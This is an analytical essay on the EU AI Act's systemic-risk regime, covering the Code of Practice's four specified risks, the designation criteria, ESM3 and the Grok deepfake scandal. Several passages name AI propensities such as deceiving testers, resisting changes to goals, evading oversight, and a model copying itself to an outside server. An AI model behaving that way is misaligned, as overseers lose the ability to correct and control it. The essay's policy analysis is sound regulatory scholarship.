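| November 2024 | Six | Mandatory | Optional |
| December 2024 | Five | Mandatory | Signatories had to consider them |
| March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| July 2025 | Four | Signatories must consider it and decide whether it is systemic | Signatories must consider them and decide whether they are systemic |

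In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had meanwhile questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. It pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign, so parts of the list might fit better in its own guidelines. That problem remains. Meta did not sign, so it has made no commitment on the four specified risks, but Article 55 applies to any model it has in the systemic-risk class.

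### The case for a short list

The chairs' statement, which appears with the text of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, supports a narrow focus. They asked the Commission to make clear that the extra duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They called this link to frontier capabilities the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and they drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They did not explain in the statement why discrimination was removed from the mandatory list, though they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

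The risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon rises with the model's capabilities. A weak model can't give a novice much that a search engine wouldn't, while a better one might help that person get past the steps where most attempts fail. A provider can therefore look for this risk before release by testing those capabilities. Better models usually give fewer false answers, however, so there is good reason to treat false answers differently from biological weapons under a definition that depends on advanced capabilities.

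The difficulty of testing is a weaker argument for leaving out discrimination. A provider can give a model thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results, although much of the harm depends on what a bank or an employer does with the model, which the provider may never see.

Experts also seem to think discrimination is within a provider's control. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures and four kinds of risk, including harmful bias and discrimination. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Between 70% and 86%, depending on the kind of risk, agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective. However, the experts were asked to imagine a competent regulator enforcing the measures, and only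 7.9% of them, or about six people, came from industry, so the survey provides little evidence about what the work would cost a company.

The argument from international practice is weaker still. In Appendix 1.4, the drafters say they took account of the international approaches mentioned in recital 110 of the Act. The recital (quoted in full in Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*) does mention weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy among the risks those approaches have identified. Anyone who relies on the recital to justify the four risks has to explain why the drafters chose only some of the risks it lists.

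A short list does make the work more predictable. A company that knows which risks it must assess can hire specialists and build tests for them a year ahead. With an open list, the regulator might decide after release that the company had overlooked a risk. When Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, he said it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. He objected to the Code as a whole, so his complaint doesn't help much in choosing between discrimination and cyberattacks as risks to require.

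### The case for equal treatment of fundamental rights

Supporters of a longer list can point to Article 3(65) of the Act, which names fundamental rights alongside public health, safety and public security without ranking them. Three of the four specified risks mainly concern safety and security. Hacker and colleagues call the absence of fundamental rights from the mandatory list "a significant gap", because discrimination and false information on a large scale could threaten society and democratic institutions to a comparable degree.

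They acknowledge one partial exception. In the entry on harmful manipulation, the drafters mention damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, including exploitation based on protected characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. The mandatory list would therefore cover a political campaign that used a model to send tailored lies to one ethnic minority, but not a recruitment program that ranked members of the same minority lower.

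Whether these harms meet the Act's definition is a separate question, and Hacker and colleagues' own evidence gives a different answer for each.

Research on discrimination is mixed. Some studies find that larger models trained with feedback on their answers show less explicit bias. Others find that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations and choices, seems to grow with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Hacker and colleagues put more weight on how models are used. They argue that the same bias does more damage in the most advanced models because companies build them into more products and people trust them more. They conclude that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, but accept that how bias changes as models advance needs more study.

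Wide use is a matter of reach, but the definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact *capabilities*. A popular but mediocre model could spread bias just as widely as a more capable one. Recital 110 gives their argument some support, since it describes systemic risks as increasing with both capability and reach. The requirement of a significant impact on the EU market is easier to meet, because biased hiring keeps employers from finding the best workers and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital.

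Their case is weaker for hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In one study they cite, the rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. They reply that a better model may make its errors more convincing. Suppose readers act on 10% of the older model's false answers and on 20% of the newer one's:

0.40 × 0.10 = 4.0% of all answers

0.29 × 0.20 = 5.8% of all answers

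The newer model would then more often mislead people into acting, even though it makes fewer mistakes. The 10% and 20% figures are invented, and a provider would need evidence of how readers behave. Hacker and colleagues concede that this leaves only "a narrow road" for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk.

They also overstate the Code's position when they write that it recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk. Appendix 1.3.2 lists the tendency to hallucinate as a possible *source* of risk. The risk itself would be a consequence, such as widespread harm to health from false medical advice.

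The link to advanced models looks clearest for environmental damage. Energy use generally rises with a model's size, and models that reason at length before answering use still more. Hacker and colleagues therefore think environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk. If they are right, it meets the Act's definition more easily than some of the rights harms that critics most want to add, even though no draft of the Code put it on the mandatory list.

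### Does the open track close the gap?

Hacker and colleagues accept that Measure 2.1(1), the Code's open track, can bring fundamental rights back into the assessment. They object that this route is indirect, so it is uncertain whether providers and the AI Office will consider discrimination or hallucinations in practice.

The Code's wording is firmer than that suggests. Signatories "will" compile a list of possible risks, and Appendix 1.1 includes non-discrimination, privacy and false content among the examples they "will draw upon". A signatory that never considers discrimination has therefore broken its commitment, but one that considers it and decides it is not a systemic risk of its model may have done everything the Code requires.

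Whether a provider keeps a risk on its list can depend on how it measures the harm. Suppose an older model screened 1 million job applications and unfairly marked down 5% of them, or 50,000. Its successor unfairly marks down 4%, but it screens 10 million applications, so the total rises to 400,000. A provider that compares the rates could conclude that the risk has fallen and drop discrimination from its list, while one that compares the number of people affected would find an eightfold increase and keep it. The Code does not specify which comparison to use, although it lists growth with a model's reach among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk.

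If the provider keeps discrimination on the list, it must assess that risk much as it would cyber offence, though it has more freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable. The gap that critics describe therefore arises mainly when the provider decides which risks to keep.

A signatory may have to revisit that decision after a serious incident. Under Measure 9.3, it must report an incident within 15 days of learning that its model's involvement led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. It must also take such incidents into account when it next compiles its list of risks. If a court found that a hiring tool had discriminated because of the model inside it, the provider could hardly ignore discrimination in its next assessment, but that assessment would come too late for the applicants who had already lost the jobs.

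Defenders of the short list can answer that other rules deal with these harms. For example, the Act's high-risk rules cover many AI systems for hiring and credit scoring. But the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, so for now they offer little protection. Under recital 118, regulators should presume that models built into very large platforms and search engines fulfil the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. The DSA requires platforms to assess discrimination, but it does not apply to a model that a company uses only inside its own recruitment software.

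Legislators can act outside the Code, as they did with sexual images. The chairs left the subject as an open question in November 2024, and the final Code includes such images among its examples for the open track. The Digital Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. For that harm, a ban may be more effective than a duty to assess the risk, though legislators can't ban every system that might discriminate.

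### The four risks and the academic literature

The academic discussion is wider, as the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues illustrates. They searched three databases for English-language academic work that linked AI with terms such as "systemic risk" and "societal harm". Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and selected 86. Uuk and colleagues derived 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of such risk from these documents.

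Comparing the descriptions of those categories with the Code gives the following result:

| Where the Code covers the subject | Categories in the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Among the four specified risks, at least in part | Control, warfare, security, information, democracy |
| Only among the types and examples for the open track | Discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, harms to non-humans, power |
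| In neither place as a risk of its own | Governance, irreversible change |

The overlap in the first row is often loose. "Security" includes arms races and geopolitical instability as well as cyberattacks, and "information" covers any large-scale influence on how people communicate and learn, whether or not anyone intends to manipulate them. A company would find it hard to assess the two categories in the last row as separate risks, because "governance" refers to regulators failing to keep up with AI and the Code treats irreversibility as a feature that can make any risk worse.

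The count of five categories out of 13 can be a misleading measure of coverage, because the categories overlap and are not ranked. Uuk and colleagues list them alphabetically because they did not try to order them by likelihood or severity. They describe their work as "purely descriptive" and did not judge whether any risk was plausible. They quote the Act's definition but apply it broadly, to large-scale threats to societies or economies, and their search covered AI in general, so a category can appear in the taxonomy without being specific to the most advanced models. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is an author of both papers, so the taxonomy is also not independent support for Hacker and colleagues.

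Uuk and colleagues report that systemic risks from AI tend to build up over time and seldom have a single source, which complicates both positions. If so, a list made up largely of attacks and accidents misses much of what researchers worry about. But gradual harms with many causes are also the hardest for a company to detect by testing a single model for a few weeks before release. Monitoring after release, which the Code also requires, would suit them better.

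### What companies publish about their risks

The public cannot easily check whether signatories have identified risks beyond the four. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The full documents go to the AI Office. A company could therefore have assessed discrimination as a systemic risk without the public knowing.

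The safety frameworks that leading companies published in 2025 stay close to the Code's list. OpenAI's, issued in April, tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to a framework that also covers weapons, cyberattacks and dangers related to loss of control. Neither company set a capability threshold for discrimination.

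Companies still address the subject. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 includes results on both social bias and hallucinations. But a test result in a report has less force than a threshold in a framework, because the company has not committed in advance to holding back a model that does badly. These frameworks also apply worldwide, and a company may give the AI Office a fuller list of risks for the EU.

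### The Commission's statement of July 2026

Two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission seemed to add a fifth risk to the Code's four. Fortune (2026) quoted a Commission statement that listed "threats to fundamental rights" after those four. Agence Europe's *Implementation of European artificial intelligence legislation and new transparency requirements to begin* dates the announcement to Friday 31 July.

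The original wording is less dramatic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says providers of the most advanced models must address "risks of large-scale harm, such as" the five dangers. "Such as" makes them examples of what the Act covers, and the sentence does not mention the Code. The Commission kept the same list when it updated the text on 3 August.

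A press statement cannot amend Appendix 1.4, so signatories still have four specified risks. But the statement makes it harder for a provider to leave out every harm to fundamental rights on the ground that Article 55 is only about safety and security, because that would contradict the Commission's public description of the article. The provider could still argue that a particular harm, such as hallucination, is not specific to advanced capabilities.

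The Commission's position was not new either. A report by EUbusiness on the July 2025 Guidelines had already listed risks to fundamental rights, risks to safety and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risks.

The Commission's early enforcement has followed the narrower list more closely. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported on the day of the statement that the AI Office would probably begin with priorities such as safety and security. When Virkkunen described the safety questions the Commission sent to developers in August, she did not mention discrimination.

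## Do the designation criteria match the Code's risks?

The Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it designates a model. A provider identifying systemic risks under the Code considers the characteristics and sources of risk in Appendix 1. Both lists include autonomy, tools and numbers of users. They differ most in how they treat a model that is widely used but not very advanced. The Commission can designate such a model because of its reach, but a risk counts as systemic under the Code only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model may lack.

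### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The annex, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, or an estimate based on the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text or images, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and specific types such as biological sequences;
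- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it;
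- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Parameters, data and compute will usually point the same way, because the first two largely determine the third.

Criterion (d) allows for a separate state of the art in each kind of input and output, so a model could trail the best ones in text and still be among the best at speech. Its mention of biological sequences is also the annex's clearest hint of a particular danger.

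The annex does not assign weights to the criteria. Under recital 111, as published on the European Commission's page, a designation should rest on "an overall assessment" of them. The Commission could therefore designate a widely used model despite its modest compute, though it would have to explain why.

### The two lists side by side

The pairing below is an interpretation of the two texts and has no official standing.

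| Item | Annex XIII | Appendix 1 of the Code | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | (a) | None | Annex only |
| Quality or size of training data | (b) | None | Annex only |
| Training compute | (c) | None | Annex only |
| Kinds of input and output | (d) | Capability to process several kinds (1.3.1) | Both |
| Benchmark results and number of tasks | (e) | None; evaluation is a method in the Code, not a source of risk | Annex only |
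| Ability to learn new tasks | (e) | Capability (1.3.1) | Both |
| Autonomy | (e) | Capability (1.3.1) and level of human oversight (1.3.3) | Both |
| Scalability | (e) | Affordance (1.3.3) | Both |
| Tools | (e) | Capability to use them (1.3.1) and access to them (1.3.3) | Both |
| Reach among businesses | (f) | Number of business users (1.3.3); risk that grows with reach (1.2.2) | Both |
| Number of end-users | (g) | Same, including users of products built on the model (1.3.3) | Both |
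| Named dangerous abilities, such as cyber offence, manipulation and evading oversight | None | 10 of the 14 capabilities (1.3.1) | Code only |
| Propensities, such as bias, deception and resistance to changes in goals | None | All 10 (1.3.2) | Code only |
| Circumstances such as release strategy, removable guardrails and risk of theft | None | 9 of the 13 affordances and other sources (1.3.3) | Code only |
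| Growth with capability, speed, chain reactions, irreversibility, harm out of proportion to its cause | None | Contributing characteristics (1.2.2) | Code only |
| Risk specific to high-impact capabilities | None | Essential characteristic (1.2.1) | Code only |
| Significant impact on the EU market | (f), through reach alone | Essential characteristic (1.2.1) | Both, in part |
| Spread across the value chain | None | Essential characteristic (1.2.1) | Code only |

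Only eight of the Code's 37 sources of risk have a named counterpart in Annex XIII. The actual overlap is somewhat larger, because an evaluation under criterion (e) could measure an ability such as hacking. But the Commission does not have to test for any particular dangerous ability before it designates a model.

Annex XIII doesn't include propensities among its criteria, so nothing in it distinguishes two models with the same size, scores and customers, even if one of them often deceives the people testing it. Under Article 90(1)(a), the scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and a tendency to deceive might well qualify. But under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model "on the basis of" the annex. After such an alert, it would have to justify the designation by the model's power or reach, even if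 the panel had raised the alert because of the deception.

A sensible reason to leave propensities out is that a model's classification would be unstable if it depended on behaviour, which a provider can change with a few days of further training. The Commission could try to add them, since Article 52(4) lets it amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "specifying and updating" the criteria, but it is debatable whether a new kind of criterion counts as an update.

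### The same fact, used for different purposes

In an answer about AI agents (software that uses a model to carry out tasks with some independence), the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission decides whether to designate it as having systemic risk. It says providers of such models must also consider autonomy and tool use when they manage risks.

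For designation, a model's autonomy is evidence of how close it is to the frontier. If the best model can work unattended for eight hours and another can do so for seven, the Commission has some reason to treat their capabilities as equivalent. It doesn't need to assess what harm the second model could do in that time.

The Code requires the provider to ask that question. In seven unattended hours, a model might be able to break into a company's network or copy itself to an outside server, so autonomy could create risks of both cyber offence and loss of control. The same autonomy adds much less danger if the model can only reach a calendar and a room-booking system. The Code therefore lists access to tools separately, and in recital (b) Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to consider the software into which others may foreseeably build the model.

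Under Annex XIII, every additional business user counts towards designation, but in a risk assessment the effect of more users depends on the risk. If twice as many businesses use a model to advise their customers, roughly twice as many people will receive bad advice. The chance that someone uses the model to build a biological weapon may hardly change, because most of the new users would never try and a single determined user was already enough to create the risk.

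The two lists also cover different people. Criterion (f) covers registered business users established in the EU, and criterion (g) covers registered end-users. The Code has no registration requirement and includes people who use a product without knowing which model it contains. A model that anyone can download may have few registered users even if thousands of companies run it.

After designation, further growth in users does not change a model's class. But Measure 7.6 gives a material change in how people use a model, or in the products built on it, as an example of a reason to update the Model Report. A provider whose business customers grew from 12,000 to 40,000 might therefore have to revise its risk estimates.

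### A widely used model below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is 60% of the threshold and about one seventy-seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The model scores below frontier models on every major benchmark, but it is cheap and reliable enough for customer service. The company has 12,000 registered business users, all in the EU, including pharmacies, insurers and lenders.

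The European Commission does not expect the provider of such a model to notify it or follow the safety and security rules unless the Commission designates the model.

If the Commission considered designating the model, its parameter count, training data, compute and benchmark results would all count against designation. Its tools might count slightly in favour, since it can look up orders and issue refunds. On reach, the Commission would start from the presumption that the model has a high impact on the internal market, because it has 12,000 registered business users in the EU and the threshold is 10,000.

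This presumption establishes only criterion (f), so the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria and make a decision, whereas the presumption based on compute is enough to put a model in the class.

The text of Article 51(1)(b) supports a decision based mainly on reach. A model qualifies if it has "capabilities *or* an impact" equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), so impact alone can be enough. It is less clear what to compare the impact with, because Article 51(1)(a) sets only a level of capability. Recital 111 helps a little by referring to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", which suggests a comparison with the effect on the EU market of models above 10^25 FLOP. If several of those models had about 15,000 business users each, the Commission could plausibly treat a model with 12,000 as having an equivalent impact.

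The company could reply that 10,000 registrations is a low threshold in a market with tens of millions of businesses. It might show that only 2,000 of its customers had used the model in the past year. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, but counts only those active during the year. Annex XIII requires only that the provider has made the model available to registered users, so inactive customers count towards the presumption. However, they weaken the claim that the model's impact is equivalent.

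The company also couldn't easily split its customers among several models, because the European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. If 7,000 businesses used the original and 5,000 others used a later version with a new name, they would probably still count as 12,000 users of one model.

Designation in this case seems legally possible but far from certain, and the Commission's pages show no earlier designation to compare it with.

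### Which risks would this provider have to assess?

Assume that the Commission designates the model and that the company has signed the Code. The danger most obviously connected with its reach is false advice. Suppose each business answers 300 customers a week with the model, and 0.5% of the answers contain a serious error about a medicine, a policy or a loan:

12,000 × 300 × 0.005 = 18,000 serious errors a week

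Compare a frontier model with an error rate of 0.1% that 1,000 businesses use in the same way:

1,000 × 300 × 0.001 = 300 serious errors a week

The weaker model does 60 times as much damage by this measure because its error rate is five times as high and it has 12 times as many business users.

On the Code's open track, the company would compare the risk with the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1. Thousands of errors about medicines and loans could have a significant impact on the EU market, and they could spread through 12,000 businesses. But the risk also has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and this one isn't, because a more capable model would make fewer mistakes. The risk grows with the model's reach, but the Code treats that as only a contributing characteristic, so it can't make up for a missing essential one.

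False advice would therefore fail the level-of-risk test that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, though it could pass their broadest one.

The company could go further and argue that its model has no high-impact capabilities, so none of its risks can be specific to them. That argument alone would remove every risk from the open track, and it is uncomfortably close to the European Commission's own reasoning in paragraph 34 of the Guidelines.

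Under Article 52(4), the Commission designates a model "as presenting systemic risks", so it would be odd for the provider to then conclude that it presented none. Measure 2.1 of the Code requires the provider to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, which would surely include the reasons for the designation. The Code also states in recital (g) that signatories should consider current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. But adoption rates can't override the Act's definition of systemic risk, because under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

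The fixed track works quite differently. The company must assess all four specified systemic risks, whatever its model's capabilities:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model well behind the frontier probably adds little to what an attacker could get from better ones.
- **Cyber offence:** the same is likely, although the tools that let the model issue refunds deserve a look.
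- **Loss of control:** limited autonomy keeps the danger low, while thousands of connected business systems raise it somewhat.
- **Harmful manipulation:** reach matters most here, since someone who gained influence over the model could address millions of customers. Accidental errors would still fall outside this risk, which concerns the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour.

The Code's reliefs for models similar to a safe reference model could shorten much of this work. Even so, the company might spend most of its effort on weapons and hacking, where its model is weak, and be allowed to leave out false advice, which is a serious risk because of the model's reach.

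A company in the same position that had not signed the Code would have no fixed list of risks to assess. On the strictest reading of Article 3(65), its designated model would pose no systemic risks, so the company would have none to assess or mitigate. It would still have to report serious incidents and secure the model. If it had released the model as open source, it would also lose its exemptions from some documentation duties, because the exemptions do not cover models in the systemic-risk class.

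### What the Commission's answers add

The European Commission nearly closed this gap in its 2024 questions and answers, published after the first draft of the Code. It described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and cited Article 3(65), which does not contain the quoted words. "Equivalent" comes from the designation rule in Article 51(1)(b), so the Commission had in effect read its power to designate models into the definition of risk.

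The Commission gives three examples of how a model below the threshold might pose systemic risks: reach, scalability and scaffolding. Scaffolding can give a model memory, tools and a way to plan, and may bring its performance up to that of a frontier model. The model could then qualify for designation through equivalent capabilities, and the resulting dangers could be specific to those capabilities. Scalability might have the same effect if a thousand copies working together could do what one copy cannot. Reach, however, does not change the model's abilities. The mismatch between designation and the Code is therefore largely confined to models that the Commission designates for reach.

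A later version, written after the third draft of the Code in March 2025, kept all three examples and the phrase about equivalent impact. But the European Commission added evaluations of capabilities to its examples of designation criteria and dropped "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" from its examples of systemic risks. The Code's drafters had just removed discrimination from their mandatory list, so the deletion may reflect that decision.

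The newest answers on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, online in April 2026, are more cautious about classification. The Commission still says that some models may present systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold, but that answer no longer mentions reach, scalability and scaffolding. This wording is compatible with the Guidelines, because a model trained very efficiently could match the most advanced models while staying below the threshold. Elsewhere on the page, the Commission still warns that "powerful AI models that are widely used" could pose systemic risks, which combines power with reach.

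The emphasis has moved towards capability, but a few edited sentences are not enough to show a change of policy. All these answers are informal explanations, and the Commission has kept impact as a ground for designation in both the Guidelines and the Service Desk answers.

*General-purpose AI model reach as criterion for systemic risk*, the external study for the Joint Research Centre, counts bias in widely used models as a systemic risk "regardless of whether their capabilities are at the technological frontier". That view would readily put the customer-service model's false advice on the list, but the study does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and its view is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk.

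### Is the gap in the law, the Code or only the wording?

One could argue from Article 51(1)(b) that the problem is only one of wording. Legislators gave the Commission the power to designate models for their impact, and that power would achieve little if those models had no systemic risks to assess. A court could avoid that result by reading "specific to" broadly, or by treating a designated model's capabilities as high-impact. Recital 111 offers some support, because it allows the thresholds for high-impact capabilities to reflect how many users a model may affect.

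On this view, the Commission needs no new powers, because it could explain in its Guidelines that a danger that led to a model's designation counts as systemic for that model. Signatories would have to take this into account, since the Code is to be read in accordance with the AI Office's guidance. The weakness is that the Commission would be asking the Court of Justice to accept a loose meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" for designated models, after using a strict one in paragraph 34.

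Someone who blames the Code for the mismatch could point out that it already requires providers to assess the four specified risks, whether or not their model has the relevant capabilities. Its drafters could also require providers of designated models to assess whatever danger the European Commission relied on in designating them. The Commission plans to consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years, so an opportunity to add this requirement should come by mid-2027.

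The drafters are not to blame for the underlying problem. The European Commission had told them that the Code should not define the Act's key concepts or update the classification criteria, so they had to copy the essential characteristics from Article 3(65). A new rule in the Code would also apply only to providers that had signed it.

If both provisions are read literally, the fault lies in the law. Article 51(1)(b) allows the Commission to designate a model for its impact, while Article 3(65) ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues would remove that tie from the definition. The false advice could then count as a systemic risk because of its harm and spread. Legislators could instead delete "or an impact" from Article 51(1)(b). That would make the Act consistent, but the Commission could no longer designate the customer-service model for its reach.

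The Commission could narrow the mismatch itself by amending Annex XIII, for instance by raising the threshold of 10,000 business users or counting only active ones. Fewer models would then face designation because of their reach. But the Commission could not use that power to rewrite Article 3(65), so the mismatch would remain for any model it did designate on that ground.

The legal explanation is the most convincing, because both halves of the mismatch are in the Act and would exist without the Code. The Commission can still limit the consequences by the reasons it gives for a designation. If it named false medical and financial advice as the danger when designating the customer-service model, the company would find it hard to justify a Model Report that left that advice out.

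## Three cases where class and risk come apart

Only general-purpose AI models can belong to the systemic-risk class. A dangerous model that does not count as general-purpose is excluded, however advanced or widely used it is. ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale, is probably one such case.

### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

A user gives ESM3 part of a protein, such as some of its amino acids, its shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Such tools help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone develop a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the provider should have to assess that danger under Article 55, but concludes that, for now, the provider is not required to.

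Their evidence is a chain of seven steps, from forming the intention to attack to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. Modest help at several steps can add up. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each step, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.8%. Raising the chance to 60% at four of them would double the total:

0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 1.6%

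These percentages are invented, and Qureshi and colleagues give no real ones. They rated the steps by their own judgement from ESM3's documentation, without experiments, and they acknowledge that the chain combines obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access into a single step. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. The paper makes a reasonable case for testing ESM3, but it does not show that the model is dangerous.

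Qureshi and colleagues put the training compute of the smallest version at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 11 times the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models, and about a ninth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

The figure looks wrong for that version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. With the 771 billion tokens of training data that they report, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

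6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes over its training data to use the claimed amount of compute. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed fewer than three passes over the same data, so the figure fits it far better. If the figure belongs to the largest version, the small one probably falls below both 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can download the small version, while EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger ones only through its own service, with safety filtering. The version easiest for an attacker to get would then be the furthest from the systemic-risk class.

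### Is a model general if it only does biology?

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Legislators did not specify whether those tasks may all belong to one field. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 could count as general within biology because it can generate new proteins, predict their shapes and identify their functions with little extra training.

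Recital 98 gives them some support. Under it, regulators should consider a model general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts). Even the small version of ESM3 has enough parameters. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had such data in mind, although they may have been thinking of language models that can also read DNA.

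ESM3 fails the second half of the Commission's rule of thumb. Under paragraph 17 of the Guidelines, a model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission explains in paragraph 19 that it chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and adds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". On that reasoning, a string of amino acids does not count, even if one could call it a language.

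The Guidelines also give examples of models that are too narrow even when trained with 10^24 FLOP, such as those that only transcribe speech, play chess, generate music or simulate weather and other physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues think these closely match ESM3. The match is looser than they suggest, because the Commission excludes each of these models only if it can do just a narrow set of tasks. The music example is the most damaging to their argument. A music generator might write lullabies, marches and film scores, but the Commission would still treat "generating music" as a narrow set of tasks. It seems to give more weight to range across fields than to variety within one.

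Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Guidelines offer ESM3 no clear route into the general-purpose category, but they do not discuss paragraph 20. Under that paragraph, a model that fails the rule of thumb can still be general-purpose in exceptional cases if it has the required generality. The Commission could apply this exception to ESM3 without amending the Guidelines. It could then designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b), relying on criterion (d) of Annex XIII, since ESM3 is among the leading models for protein design.

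However, if the Commission accepted generality within biology, it would find it hard to reject generality within other fields. A weather model that forecasts storms, floods and heatwaves could then qualify as a general-purpose model, and its maker would take on the documentation and copyright duties of a general-purpose provider. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a specialised model directly under the Annex XIII criteria. This would leave the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged, but it would require new legislation.

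Under the current Guidelines, ESM3 is outside the class, so EvolutionaryScale does not have to assess its risks under Article 55. The Commission's reading of the present Act and that of Hacker and colleagues lead to the same result, because both apply only to general-purpose models. If legislators adopted the wider definition of systemic risk that Hacker and colleagues propose, it could cover the danger from ESM3, but EvolutionaryScale would still have no duties unless legislators also extended Article 55 to specialised models.

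Designation would also have limits. Qureshi and colleagues say restricting access is the typical way to reduce this kind of danger, but EvolutionaryScale cannot take back the copies of the small version that people have already downloaded. If the company signed the Code, it would also have to assess harmful manipulation, which makes little sense for a model that produces proteins.

### Sexual images of real people

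The harm is easier to establish for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Users then asked the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexual images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026).

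X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January it promised to stop users from depicting people in revealing clothing, but only where such images are illegal, according to Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

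It is unclear whether the image model is in the systemic-risk class. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of xAI's language model Grok-3 is far above the threshold. But a chatbot can pass image requests to a separate model, and press reports on the scandal do not give that model's training compute.

A "nudification" app, which only undresses people in photographs, is easier to classify. The European Commission considers a model trained specifically to fill in damaged or missing parts of images too narrow to be general-purpose, even with 10^24 FLOP of training. Replacing clothing with a naked body is much the same task, so the model behind the app would probably fall outside Chapter V, and its provider would not have even the basic duties.

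Suppose instead that the images come from a frontier model that can also write, program and reason. On the Commission's reading, its capabilities put it in the class regardless of the images it produces. On Hacker and colleagues' reading, it must also present a systemic risk. Its ability to help with cyberattacks could meet that requirement, so the sexual images might never affect its classification.

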